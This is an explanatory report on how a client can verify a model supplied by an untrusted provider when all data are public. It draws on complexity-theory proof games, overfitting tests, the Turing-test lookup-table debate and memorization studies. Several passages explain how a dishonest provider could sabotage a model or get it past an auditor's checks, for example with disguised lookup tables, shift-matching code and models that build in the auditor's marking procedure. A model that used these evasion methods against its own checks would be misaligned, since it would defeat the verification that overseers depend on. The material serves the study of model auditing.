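# Verifying a model from an untrusted provider when all the data are public

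## The setting: a client, an untrusted provider and a public dataset

A machine-learning model is a program fitted to examples. A learning algorithm takes cases with known answers and adjusts the program until it reproduces most of those answers. The user then relies on the program for cases whose answers nobody knows yet. Often the user gets the model from someone else. For example, a hospital might buy one that predicts which patients will respond to a drug, or a pension fund might buy one that predicts share returns. Buyers normally protect themselves by testing the model on new cases before accepting it. This report examines what a buyer can still find out when there are no new cases and the seller has already seen all the old ones.

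Satrajit Chatterjee of Google and Alan Mishchenko of the University of California, Berkeley, first posed the problem in this form in a paper they circulated in 2019. In the published version, *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting* (2020), a character called Arthur has a public dataset S and wants a model made from it. He could make one himself, but he gives the job to Merlin, whom he does not trust. Merlin returns a model M and discloses nothing about how he built it. The examples in S come from a distribution D, on which the model will have to work. New examples from D arrive slowly. Chatterjee and Mishchenko's examples of such data include the quarterly accounts of public companies with their stock-market returns, and public health records of treatments and patient outcomes.

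Four conditions make it hard for Arthur to verify Merlin's model. The data are public, so Merlin has read every example on which Arthur could test him. Arthur cannot get fresh samples before he has to decide. He does not trust Merlin, so he must allow for the worst model Merlin could construct as well as for honest mistakes. Merlin also does not disclose how he trained the model.

Because Merlin keeps the training secret, Arthur cannot tell how much to discount a good fit to S. Suppose Merlin tried a million models and delivered the one that happened to fit S best. A statistician who knew about the million attempts would discount the good fit heavily. But as Chatterjee and Mishchenko point out, the delivered model shows no trace of the larger space that Merlin searched. Alternatively, Merlin may have searched a far smaller space than the type of model suggests, and then a heavy discount would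 be unfair to him.

A provider might cheat for profit. *Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a pharmaceutical company that runs a large study of two drugs and releases a complex model along with the results. The model fits the study data perfectly, and doctors use it to choose treatments. But the company has designed the model to recommend the wrong drug for one group of future patients, because it hopes to sell them a third drug. Repeating the study to check the model would cost too much.

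### Overfitting and the held-out test

An example is an input paired with its label, the correct answer. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on which Chatterjee and Mishchenko ran most of their experiments, the input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels and the label is the digit it shows. The training data are the examples from which Merlin builds the model, 60,000 of them for MNIST. Generalization is the model's accuracy on new cases, meaning the probability that it labels a new draw from D correctly. The generalization gap is the model's accuracy on the training data minus its accuracy on new cases.

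A model overfits when it fits the training data in ways that do not carry over to new cases. A crude example is a lookup table that stores every training input with its label and returns a fixed answer, such as "0", for everything else. This table scores 100% on the MNIST training data, but on new images it is right only when the digit is a 0, about one time in ten.

Neural networks can generalize nearly as badly. Chatterjee and Mishchenko trained one on MNIST after shuffling the labels, which left no relation between image and digit to learn. It still reached 91.27% accuracy on its shuffled training data, but only 9.73% on images it had not seen. A network of the same design, trained for 100 passes on the true labels, reached 99.90% on its training data and 98.24% on unseen images. A buyer who saw only the two training scores would think both models were decent.

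Nobody can compute accuracy on D, because we are never given the precise form of the distribution (*Dive into Deep Learning*, chapter *Generalization*). Practitioners estimate this accuracy by withholding some examples from training and scoring the finished model on them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the whole field as relying on one method, which is to split the data in two, let model builders do whatever they like with the training part, and rank the resulting models on the test part.

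### Why a fresh test works against any Merlin

Suppose for a moment that Arthur does have fresh samples: n labelled examples that he draws from D after Merlin has handed over M. He runs M on each and writes down 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Merlin committed himself to M before the draws, so the n results are independent of one another, and each has an expected value equal to M's true accuracy A. Call their average Â. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average can stray from its expected value, then gives

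P(|Â − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Arthur chooses the risk of error he can live with, say 5%, sets the right-hand side equal to it and solves for the margin, much as lecture notes from Northeastern University do for the one-sided version:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n).

With n = 1,000, the margin is √(3.69/2,000), or about 0.043, so a thousand fresh examples are enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so it is 13.6 points for a hundred examples and 1.4 for ten thousand. The bound covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller. In an illustration from the Czech Technical University (2021), a predictor with a true error rate of 17% gets 15.6% of 1,000 test examples wrong, a difference of 1.4 points.

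The margin in this calculation is the same whether M is a lookup table, an honestly trained network or a sabotaged one, and whether it has ten parameters or ten billion. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, use the same argument to show that checking a model can take far fewer samples than learning one. To tell whether a proposed model's error is comfortably below a threshold ε or above it, a client needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, even if the provider has unlimited computing power. Learning an equally good model from scratch takes a number of samples that grows with the richness of the class of candidate models and can be arbitrarily large.

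The test measures average accuracy, so it can miss failures confined to a small group. If the drug company's model fails only for a group that makes up 1% of patients, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, which 1,000 samples cannot reliably detect.

Arthur's main problem is getting enough fresh examples. A company that reports quarterly adds four a year, so collecting a thousand would take 250 years. Pooling many companies gives more examples per quarter, but their returns move together with the market, so they aren't the independent draws that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

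The same test is unreliable on S, although S is large and already available, because Merlin can see S when he builds M. According to lecture slides from the Austrian research institute ISTA (2018), the test score is an unbiased estimate of true accuracy if the test examples are independent draws from the distribution and the model "was chosen independently of them". When M depends on S, the ones and zeros that Arthur writes down are no longer random draws with expected value A. For a lookup table, they are all ones, whatever the value of A. If Arthur ignored this and put n = 60,000 into the formula, he would get a margin of about half a percentage point and conclude that a lookup table for MNIST is more than 99% accurate, when its true accuracy is near 10%.

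Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, for any one model fixed before the sample is drawn, at most 5% of the samples Arthur might draw will mislead him about that model by more than the margin. It does not guarantee that a given sample will be reliable for every model. Merlin sees the sample before he chooses a model, so he can look for one about which it misleads Arthur, and the lookup table is always such a model. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) likewise attributes the difficulty of scoring a model on its own training data to the failure of standard concentration results such as Hoeffding's inequality.

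This can happen without malice, and even if Merlin never sees the examples. In machine-learning competitions, the organisers keep the test data secret and publish only scores. But according to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), once a team adjusts its model in response to a score, the model depends on the test data and the assumption behind the test no longer holds. Teams' scores on the public leaderboard then keep improving while the true performance of their models does not. Arthur is worse off than the organisers. Setting aside part of S would not help him, because Merlin has a copy of all of it.

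### Arthur, Merlin and what counts as a proof

The names come from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. In 1985 László Babai introduced a kind of proof that takes the form of a game. In Babai and Moran (1988), the players are King Arthur and Merlin. Arthur recognises Merlin's supernatural intellect but does not trust him, and Merlin has to convince him that some statement is true. Merlin can compute anything, while Arthur has limited time and chooses his moves by tossing coins. If Merlin plays as well as possible, he wins with probability above 2/3 when the statement is true and below 1/3 when it is false. Arthur can make the chance of error as small as he likes by repeating the game and taking the majority result.

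These two requirements are called completeness and soundness, and they apply to any test Arthur might use on a model. A test is complete if an honest Merlin with a good model can pass it. It is sound if a bad model rarely passes, whatever Merlin does. Arthur can easily meet either requirement alone, by accepting every model for completeness or rejecting every model for soundness.

The fresh-sample test has both. Say Arthur wants at least 90% accuracy, draws 1,000 fresh examples and accepts M if it gets at least 94.3% of them right. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, a model whose true accuracy is below 90% passes at most 2.5% of the time, and a model whose true accuracy is 98.6% or more fails at most 2.5% of the time. The test gives no such guarantee for models in between, and an honest Merlin's model with 93% accuracy will probably fail.

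Arthur the client is verifying a different kind of claim from Arthur the king. In a standard proof system, both sides start from the same known statement, such as that a particular formula has no solution or that two particular networks of points and lines have different structures. The king has all the information he needs to check the statement and lacks only the time. Merlin's claim about M concerns D, which the client doesn't know and couldn't work out from M and S even with unlimited time. Goldwasser and colleagues draw this contrast with older work on delegating computations to untrusted parties. They also point out that the client in that work wants to know that the other side ran a program correctly. Here a correct run would not be enough, because an algorithm can run correctly and still produce a poor model.

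Babai and Moran require the verifier to toss the coins that supply the proof's randomness, because the proof is convincing only if the prover could not arrange the outcome. In the fresh-sample test, the new examples serve the same purpose as the coins, since they are random draws that Merlin could not foresee when he built M. In the public-data setting, Arthur can still toss as many coins as he likes, but they give him no information about D. The random draws that do carry such information are in S, which Merlin has read. Interactive proofs for learning, a field started by Goldwasser and colleagues, keep the untrusted provider but give the client at least a few samples of his own.

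### The model as a certificate

Complexity theory also has a model for what might take the place of fresh samples. It is called a certificate, and it may be hard to find but is easy to check. Babai's 1990 paper *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* illustrates the idea with a fable. Arthur orders Merlin to marry off 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple likes each other. Merlin sees at once that this is impossible, and he first tries to prove it by going through every possible set of couples, far more than Arthur could check in the lifetime of the universe. Then a visiting mathematician tells him what to look for, and Merlin finds 79 knights who between them care for only 78 ladies. Arthur can check this quickly, and it proves that the task is impossible.

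Chatterjee and Mishchenko ask whether a model could be a certificate of this kind for its own generalization. This would require what they call an intrinsic method, which detects overfitting using only the model and its training data. Such a method cannot use scores on withheld examples, or knowledge of how the provider searched or which class of models he searched. They imagine having enough computing power to list every neural network up to a certain size. Many of these networks would fit the data well, but only some of those would generalize. If an intrinsic method could identify the ones that do, passing it would be evidence of a network's accuracy, however Merlin had found the network. Withholding part of the data would not help, because the list would already include networks that fit both the training part and the withheld part but no other data. In a footnote, they wonder what withholding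 data would even mean here.

They remark that if the intrinsic method were also efficient, supervised learning would be in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in a reasonable time (technically, a time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem). One such problem is whether some network of a given size labels all of S correctly. The certificate is the network itself, and Arthur checks it by running it on S. Learning requires a network that also does well on D, which Arthur cannot establish by running it on S. If the intrinsic method were efficient, the network could still be the certificate, and Arthur would check it by applying that method.

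The remark is only one sentence in the paper, and it needs a qualification if taken strictly. Unlike the input to an NP problem, which determines the answer, S and M do not determine how well M does on D, because different distributions can produce the same S. If D produced only the examples in S, for instance, even a lookup table would be perfect. So an intrinsic method could at best be right for most draws of S, or for the kinds of distribution found in practice, and its certificates would be closer to Babai's overwhelming statistical evidence than to a set of 79 knights.

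Even a certificate of that weaker kind would shift work to Merlin. Chatterjee and Mishchenko make him responsible for finding and presenting the most convincing version of his model, so Arthur may reject a good model that is presented unconvincingly. They would like learning algorithms eventually to work like solvers for logical formulas, which can return an answer together with a certificate that the formula has a solution or that it has none. Their own candidate for an intrinsic method, counterfactual simulation, detected overfitting in their experiments, but they also worked out how a dishonest Merlin could get a lookup table past it. They left open whether any method can withstand such a Merlin, even for learning tasks of practical interest.

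## Why a black box cannot be told from a lookup table

With black-box access, Arthur can only submit inputs to M and see its outputs. Chatterjee and Mishchenko write that if he also submits only inputs from S, "it appears there is little he can do" to tell a good model from a lookup table. They don't prove this claim, and turn instead to what he could do with more access. But the claim has a short proof, and it shows which of Arthur's limitations matter.

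### The argument

Arthur receives either a good model G or a lookup table T that gives the same answer as G on every input in S, and he does not know which. He may use any test that queries only inputs in S. The test may be adaptive, with each query chosen based on the answers so far. It may also be randomized, with coin tosses deciding what to ask or how to judge the answers.

Imagine that Arthur tosses all his coins in advance and writes down the results. His first query then depends on nothing else. It is an input in S, so G and T give the same answer to it. His next query depends only on the coins and on that answer, so it is the same whichever model he has, and again the answers agree. This continues for as long as he goes on asking. When he stops, he has the same record of questions and answers in both cases, and he reaches the same verdict. Since this is true for every possible result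 of the coin tosses,

P(Arthur accepts G) = P(Arthur accepts T).

A test that accepts the good model 95% of the time therefore accepts the table 95% of the time. Arthur can make the test sounder only by making it less complete. More computing power or more queries would not help him. Once he has submitted every input in S, he has one answer per example and could write out T from them himself.

Chatterjee and Mishchenko trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, on MNIST. It correctly labelled all 60,000 training images and 95.58% of the images it had not seen. The MNIST lookup table also labels every training image correctly but is nearly useless on new ones, so no test that uses only the training images can tell the two apart.

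### An example with 20-bit inputs

Suppose each input is a string of 20 bits, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and D produces them all equally often. The correct label is the first bit. S holds 1,000 different inputs with their labels, and half of these inputs start with a 0. Arthur does not know the rule.

An honest Merlin delivers a model that returns the first bit, which is always right, while a dishonest Merlin delivers a table of the 1,000 examples that returns 0 for every other input. The table is right on its 1,000 stored inputs and on the 523,788 others that start with a 0, for a total of 524,788 out of 1,048,576. That is 50.05%, barely better than guessing.

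Arthur can submit all 1,000 inputs in any order and as often as he likes, and both models will always answer correctly. The table is one of 2^1,047,576 models that are perfect on S, since each way of labeling the remaining inputs gives a different model. By Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than one in 10⁸⁰ of these models is at least 51% accurate. A perfect score on S is therefore evidence of accuracy only if Arthur has some reason to think that Merlin did not pick one of the less accurate models.

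Twenty fresh labelled examples would practically settle the matter. The table would get all twenty right about one time in a million.

### What the argument takes for granted

The table has to agree with the good model on S even where the good model is wrong. The MNIST network that reached 99.90% on its training data got about 60 of the 60,000 images wrong, and a table of the true labels would differ from it on those images. If Arthur distrusted every model with a perfect score to guard against such tables, he would also turn away the random forest, which is perfect on S and generalizes well. Merlin can also copy the network's mistakes by training it himself, running it once over S and storing its answers in place of the true labels. He might deliver this table instead of the network because, like the drug company in the previous section, he wants the model to fail on new cases, and a sound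 test has to work whatever his reasons are.

The argument also assumes that Arthur sees only M's outputs. Confidences for each class would help him little, since a table can store those too. M's size and speed look more useful. An MNIST image takes up 6,272 bits, so a table that stores all 60,000 images needs about 376 million bits. Chatterjee and Mishchenko's networks have 335,114 parameters, or about 2.7 million bits at 8 bits each. If Arthur could see M's size, he would spot that table.

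But Merlin can store a 32-bit fingerprint of each image instead of the image itself, along with 4 bits for the digit. He computes the fingerprints with a fixed formula, and if two images share a fingerprint, he tries another formula. The table then takes 36 × 60,000 = 2.16 million bits, which is less than the network takes. It can answer quickly, and Merlin can add a delay if it answers too quickly.

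The provider could also hide the overfitting in an ordinary network. Chatterjee and Mishchenko's network for shuffled labels has as many parameters and does as many multiplications per image as their networks for the true labels, so neither its size nor its speed would reveal the overfitting. Size becomes evidence only when a model is much smaller than any table of the labels could be, a case covered in a later section.

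In practice, how much an auditor gains from seeing more than a model's outputs depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied what information they received. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different input. More queries and larger auditing networks helped more than internal access did when the task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups of people.

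A further condition is that S covers only a small part of what D can produce. Let c be the probability that a new case from D is already in S, and let g be the accuracy of the table's fixed answer on cases that are not. If the stored labels are correct, the table's accuracy is

c + (1 − c)g.

In the 20-bit example, c is about 0.001 and g about 0.5. For MNIST, c is practically zero, because a new image almost never matches an old one in every pixel. But suppose a hospital records only a patient's age in ten bands, their sex and three yes-or-no symptoms. That gives only 160 kinds of patient, and a few thousand records might cover nearly all of them. With c close to 1, the table is about as good as any model could be, and Arthur loses nothing by accepting it. A table can also do well on new cases that don't exactly repeat old ones, as the next section explains.

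Finally, Arthur must not know any labels outside S. This fails for handwritten digits, because he can write new ones and label them himself. MNIST is convenient for experiments, but a buyer of a digit reader would never be in Arthur's position. A buyer of a model that predicts share returns from company accounts would be, because nobody can label this quarter's accounts until the returns come in.

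### Queries outside the dataset

The proof covers only tests that use inputs from S, but Arthur has the model and can submit other inputs. This is the most serious objection to the argument, and it applies to some extent even when he doesn't know the right answers. If he submits twenty random inputs to the crude table in the 20-bit example, it will almost certainly return twenty zeros. A good model for evenly split labels would do that about one time in a million, so Arthur has good reason to be suspicious. Merlin can easily fix this by making the table return the second bit, instead of 0, for inputs it doesn't contain. The table then gives a natural-looking mixture of zeros and ones but is still right only about half the time.

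Arthur does better if he can produce new inputs whose labels he knows. For example, a 7 shifted one pixel to the left is still a 7, but a table that requires exact matches has no entry for it and will return "0". Arthur therefore seems able to detect the table without collecting new data.

*Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) turned this idea into a statistical test for a related problem. Researchers have used the same public test sets for years and may have overfitted to them, but fresh test sets from the same distribution are usually unavailable. The test is meant to detect, from the old examples alone, whether a model depends on them.

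For each image that the model classifies correctly, the method searches for a small change that makes the model misclassify it. It leaves the other images unchanged. On ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, the search tried shifts of up to five pixels in each direction, which gives 120 shifted copies of each image. The most effective version of the search chose the copy that the model got wrong with the greatest confidence.

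A plain count of errors on the altered images would exaggerate the error rate, because the search looks for failures. Werpachowski and colleagues therefore give each error a weight. If the search moves n correctly classified images onto the same misclassified one, an error there counts as 1/(1 + n). For example, if four equally likely images are shifted copies of one another, and the model gets three right and one wrong, its true error rate is 1/4. The search moves the three onto the fourth, so all four altered images are errors, but each counts as 1/4 and the average is still 1/4.

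If the model is independent of the sample, the weighted and ordinary error rates estimate the same number, so they should be close. Dependence on the sample tends to make the ordinary rate too low, but it affects the weighted rate less because the model has never seen many of the altered images. A large gap between the two rates is therefore evidence of dependence.

A crude lookup table would fail this test. With ten equally common classes, 90% of its stored images have a label other than the default, so the table mislabels any shifted copy of them. Only one image moves onto each such copy, so each error counts as 1/2. The weighted error rate is therefore about 45%, while the ordinary error rate is zero.

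The method assumes that altering an image preserves its label and that D is about as likely to produce the altered image as the original. Werpachowski and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable for small shifts of ImageNet photographs, because the people who collected them did not insist on centring the subject. The researchers exclude MNIST, where the digits are centred. This weakens the example of the shifted 7. If D produces only centred digits, a model can fail on every shifted digit and still be excellent on D, and Arthur would be wrong to reject it.

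When applied to the image classifier VGG16 and all 1,271,167 of its ImageNet training images, the test rejected independence between the model and the data at a confidence level of 99.9994%. But it was not very sensitive. Versions that used random shifts, or the smallest shift that caused an error, detected no dependence, and neither did a simpler version that compared separate confidence intervals for the two error rates. On the ImageNet test set, the main version found no sign of dependence (p = 0.96). This could mean that researchers have not overfitted the test set, or that the method is too weak, since it also failed to detect dependence on a similar number of training images.

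A positive result would be hard for Arthur to use. Every trained model depends on its training data, including an honest one like VGG16, so if Arthur rejected every model that depends on S, he would reject all the good ones. He would have to judge by the size of the gap instead, and Werpachowski and colleagues did not design the test to determine how large a gap is acceptable.

Merlin can also prepare for the test. He adds a few lines of code that compare each query with the stored images at all 120 shifts and return the label of any image that matches where the two overlap. The table now labels every shifted copy correctly, so the search finds no failures and both error rates are zero, but its accuracy on new photographs has barely changed.

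Arthur could then try rotations, changes of brightness or larger shifts without announcing which, but this secrecy helps him only if Merlin cannot work out the expected answers. To mark M's answers, Arthur needs a procedure that takes an input and a label and returns pass or fail. If this procedure relies only on S and common knowledge, Merlin can build it into the model, which then tries the possible labels for each input and returns the first that passes. This model passes every such check, whatever random choices Arthur makes. For checks that compare several answers with one another, Merlin can look for a model that satisfies all of them together.

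Such a model is only as accurate as Arthur's marking. If he marks it only on shifted copies of old images, it can be useless on new ones. At the other extreme, Arthur could train his own model on part of S, check it on the rest, and mark M by how often it agrees with his model on new inputs. He can trust that check because he knows he kept the two parts separate. If M agrees with his model on nearly all inputs from D, then M is nearly as accurate as his model. But he has then done the job he wanted Merlin to do, and he cannot recognise a model that is better than his own.

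*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves a similar limit for audits that query a company's model to check whether it treats groups fairly. If the company knows which models the auditor would find plausible, and at least one of those is fair, it can always give answers that look both fair and honest. An auditor who relies on a reference dataset therefore has to keep it private.

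Arthur's reference dataset, S, is public. To get a check that Merlin cannot prepare for, Arthur would need information that Merlin lacks, such as unpublished cases or outcomes he has measured himself. That information would be fresh data, so Arthur would no longer be in the setting that Chatterjee and Mishchenko describe.

### Block's talking table and Shieber's reply

Philosophers have argued about a similar table for decades. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle pass by looking up a stored response to every possible input. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) imagines programmers listing every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence,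 the machine finds the stored conversations that begin that way, picks one and types its next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour already shows that it lacks intelligence.

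Unlike Merlin's table, Block's machine has a good answer to everything the judge might say, so Block has to look inside to find fault with it. By Arthur's standard it would be an excellent model, because generalization depends only on a model's answers to new cases, not on how it finds them. Merlin's table has answers only for S and does badly on almost everything else. Arthur wants to look inside M only because he cannot test it on new cases.

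An obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is.

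*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) accepts that such a machine is logically possible but argues that the Turing test can rule it out in practice. The first of the argument's two parts is statistical and resembles the fresh-sample test. The judge tries a random sample of all possible lines of questioning and uses the result to draw a conclusion about the rest. Suppose the sample contains k lines of questioning and the machine responds sensibly to at least 75% of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, the probability of such a good result would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and about 1 in 10²⁷ for k = 1,000.

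The other part concerns storage, since a table that covers a fixed fraction of all possible conversations has to grow exponentially with their length. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is about 2⁶⁷⁰. Written English carries about one bit of information per character, so by this estimate a conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, is too long for any table that could physically exist. Speaking that many words takes less than a minute at normal speed. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a conversation of 800 words would be too long. A machine that keeps passing such tests must be doing something other than looking up stored replies.

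Shieber's judge can invent questions that the programmers never saw and tell whether the replies make sense. Arthur can invent inputs too, such as the accounts of an imaginary company, but he can't say what the right answers would be. The limit on storage doesn't help him either. No physical table could cover even a small fraction of the 2^6,272 (about 10¹⁸⁸⁸) possible MNIST images, but Merlin only needs a table of the 60,000 in S, which fits on any phone, because those are the only images whose labels Arthur can look up.

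Shieber also considers a "cooked demo", in which the judge keeps to a line of conversation that the machine's programmers have prepared it for. The transcript looks convincing to an onlooker but is not evidence of the machine's general ability. A Turing test fails this way only if the judge colludes or is careless. Arthur can end up with a cooked demo even if he is honest and careful, because Merlin has already read every question in S and its answer.

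## Memorizing and generalizing: which lookup tables work on new cases

Merlin's lookup table fails because it responds poorly to inputs it does not contain. Some other models also store every training example and still do well on new cases, so knowing that M is a lookup table would not tell Arthur whether it generalizes.

### Models that store every example

In a simpler version of the MNIST task, the model only has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Merlin's exact-match table gives its fixed answer, "0 to 4", for every new image, and is right about half the time.

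A table that covers every possible input is as accurate as a rule, and the hospital's table of 160 kinds of patient covers nearly every possible input. Chatterjee and Mishchenko give the example of a function that takes three bits, a, b and c, and returns a. A programmer can write it as that rule or as a list of the four inputs for which the answer is 1. The rule and the list give the same answers on all eight possible inputs.

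Most lookup tables cannot cover every input, but they can have a better rule for inputs they don't contain. The nearest-neighbour method stores all the training data, finds the stored example most similar to a new input and returns that example's label. It scores 100% on its training images, since each is its own nearest neighbour. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) tried it on the two-class digit task, and it labelled 97% of new images correctly. The exact-match table stores the same images and labels, and differs only in what it does when nothing matches.

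Pixel similarity predicts an image's label well for digits but poorly for photographs. Chatterjee also tried the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, with the kinds split into two groups of five. It again scored 100% on the training images but only 63% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. If Arthur opened the two models, he would find the same few lines of code in each, along with a full copy of its training data.

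A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a certain pixel is darker than some threshold, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf that holds a label. In Chatterjee and Mishchenko's random forests for MNIST, each tree had about 14,000 nodes when trained on the true labels and about 70,000 when trained on shuffled ones. About half the nodes are leaves, so the 60,000 training images average roughly nine per leaf with the true labels and fewer than two with the shuffled ones. Their informal explanation is that images with something in common end up in the same leaf, while images with little in common each need their own. The forest trained on shuffled labels, in which most leaves held a single image, did no better than chance on new images.

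A good tree can also have one leaf per training example, so this is not a reliable sign of overfitting. If a tree fits the data perfectly, all the training images in a leaf normally have the same label. Merlin can keep adding questions until every training image has its own leaf, and give each new leaf the label of the leaf it came from. The larger tree gives the same answers as the original on all images, including new ones.

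### A network of small tables

Chatterjee asked how much a model could learn by memorizing alone, without the similarity measure that nearest neighbour uses. For the two-class digit task, with each of the 784 pixels reduced to black or white, a single table would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, or about 10²³⁶, and the training images would fill at most 60,000 of them. Chatterjee therefore built a network of tables, each small enough to fill.

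Each table reads k bits and has 2ᵏ rows, one for each pattern those bits can form. Chatterjee fills each row with the label, 0 or 1, that is more common among the training examples with that pattern. A coin toss decides ties and rows with no examples. In the paper's example, a table reads the first two bits of seven training examples. Four have the pattern 00, and three of those four have the label 1, so the table returns 1 for 00.

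The tables are arranged in layers. Each table in the first layer takes k randomly chosen pixels as input, and each table in a later layer takes the outputs of k randomly chosen tables from the layer before. Every table is trained to predict the final label. Chatterjee fills the first layer, runs the training images through it, uses its outputs to fill the second layer, and continues until a single table gives the final answer. Training consists only of counting, without search or gradual adjustment of weights.

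When k = 8, a table has only 256 rows and each row gets about 234 training images on average, so a new image usually falls into a row that training images have already filled. A network with five layers of 1,024 such tables and one output table scored 89% on the training images and 87% on new ones. The average accuracy of a single table on the training images rose from 61% in the first layer to 74% in the second and 88% in the fifth.

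Chatterjee then varied k, and repeated the experiment with shuffled labels:

| Bits each table reads (k) | True labels, training images | True labels, new images | Shuffled labels, training images | Shuffled labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 66% | 51% | 53% |
| 4 | 81% | 81% | 53% | 54% |
| 8 | 89% | 87% | 60% | 51% |
| 12 | 99% | 90% | 82% | 51% |
| 14 | 100% | 83% | 92% | 51% |
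| 16 | 100% | 66% | 98% | 52% |

On the true labels, the network with k = 12 memorized nearly all its training data and also did best on new images. The networks with k = 14 and k = 16 both fitted the training data perfectly, but the first classified 83% of new images correctly and the second 66%. The network with k = 2 had no generalization gap, but it was no better on new images than the one with k = 16.

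The best of these networks scored higher than logistic regression, a simple statistical method (87%), but lower than nearest neighbour (97%) and a standard neural network (98%). On the photographs, it and nearest neighbour both scored 63%, while the neural network scored 71%. Chatterjee could not explain why the method generalizes, and noted that not every network of small tables does, even with k = 2. So Arthur could not accept such a network just because he recognised the design.

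### Neural networks trained on random labels

Chatterjee's work grew out of a dispute about whether neural networks memorize. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on true labels and again on random ones. A network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images both times. On new images, it got 85.75% right after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, which is about chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, even though the researchers had not adjusted any training settings for random labels.

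Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels for n examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For MNIST, that is 2 × 60,000 + 784 = 120,784 parameters, about a third as many as Chatterjee and Mishchenko's networks have.

These results undermined the usual explanation of why networks generalize. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the classical theorems limit the generalization gap for every model in a class at once, provided the class is not too flexible. If the class can fit any labels, the limits are too loose to be informative. In newer explanations, training picks out a simple model, such as one with small weights, from the many that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity in a single model to generalization.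 Arthur would need such a theorem, because he has a single model and does not know which class Merlin searched. A later section covers the closest result, which applies to models with very short descriptions.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues replied that networks learn real data differently from noise. They trained a network 100 times, each time from different random weights and for a single pass over the data. With real data, the network got some examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. Random examples differed much less in how often the network got them right, as one would expect if it had to store each one separately. When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted the false labels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during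 training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. They concluded that networks learn shared patterns first and use brute-force memorization only for what is left.

Chatterjee's tables weaken part of this argument. They reached 81% on the true training labels with k = 4 but needed k = 12 to reach 82% on the shuffled ones. Real data are therefore easier to fit even for a method that only memorizes, so the same difference in a neural network does not show that the network is doing anything other than memorizing. However, Chatterjee and Mishchenko's circuit tests, described in the next section, suggest that even networks trained on shuffled labels do not simply store each image separately.

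Whether a network memorizes first also depends on its size. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on division modulo a prime number p, where a divided by b is the number x for which b times x leaves remainder a when divided by p. The networks trained on half of all pairs (a, b) and were tested on the other half. Some of the smaller networks could have memorized the training half, but they became accurate on both halves at about the same time. Larger ones often fitted the training half first and became accurate on the other half only later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye found that the delay first appears at roughly the size where a network can memorize as many random labels as there are training pairs faster than it can learn the rule. If Merlin stopped training one of the larger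 networks during the delay, the network would answer at least 99% of S correctly, as it would after further training, but it would do worse on new pairs.

### How much language models memorize

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. If it completes a passage from its training data word for word, it may have stored the passage, or it may be good at predicting text. For example, a model that can calculate 2¹⁰⁰ need not have stored the answer. To separate the two, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how many bits shorter a description of the training text becomes when it can use the model, then subtracts the part that general knowledge of such text would account for.

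The researchers first trained models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models stored small datasets completely, but on larger ones the total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With real text, the models stored individual passages until this capacity was full. As the dataset grew further, they stored less about each passage and predicted new text better. When the dataset was very small, a model could be made to complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. When the dataset was large enough, the model completed training passages at almost the same rate as passages it had never seen, so completing a training passage was no longer evidence that the model had stored it.

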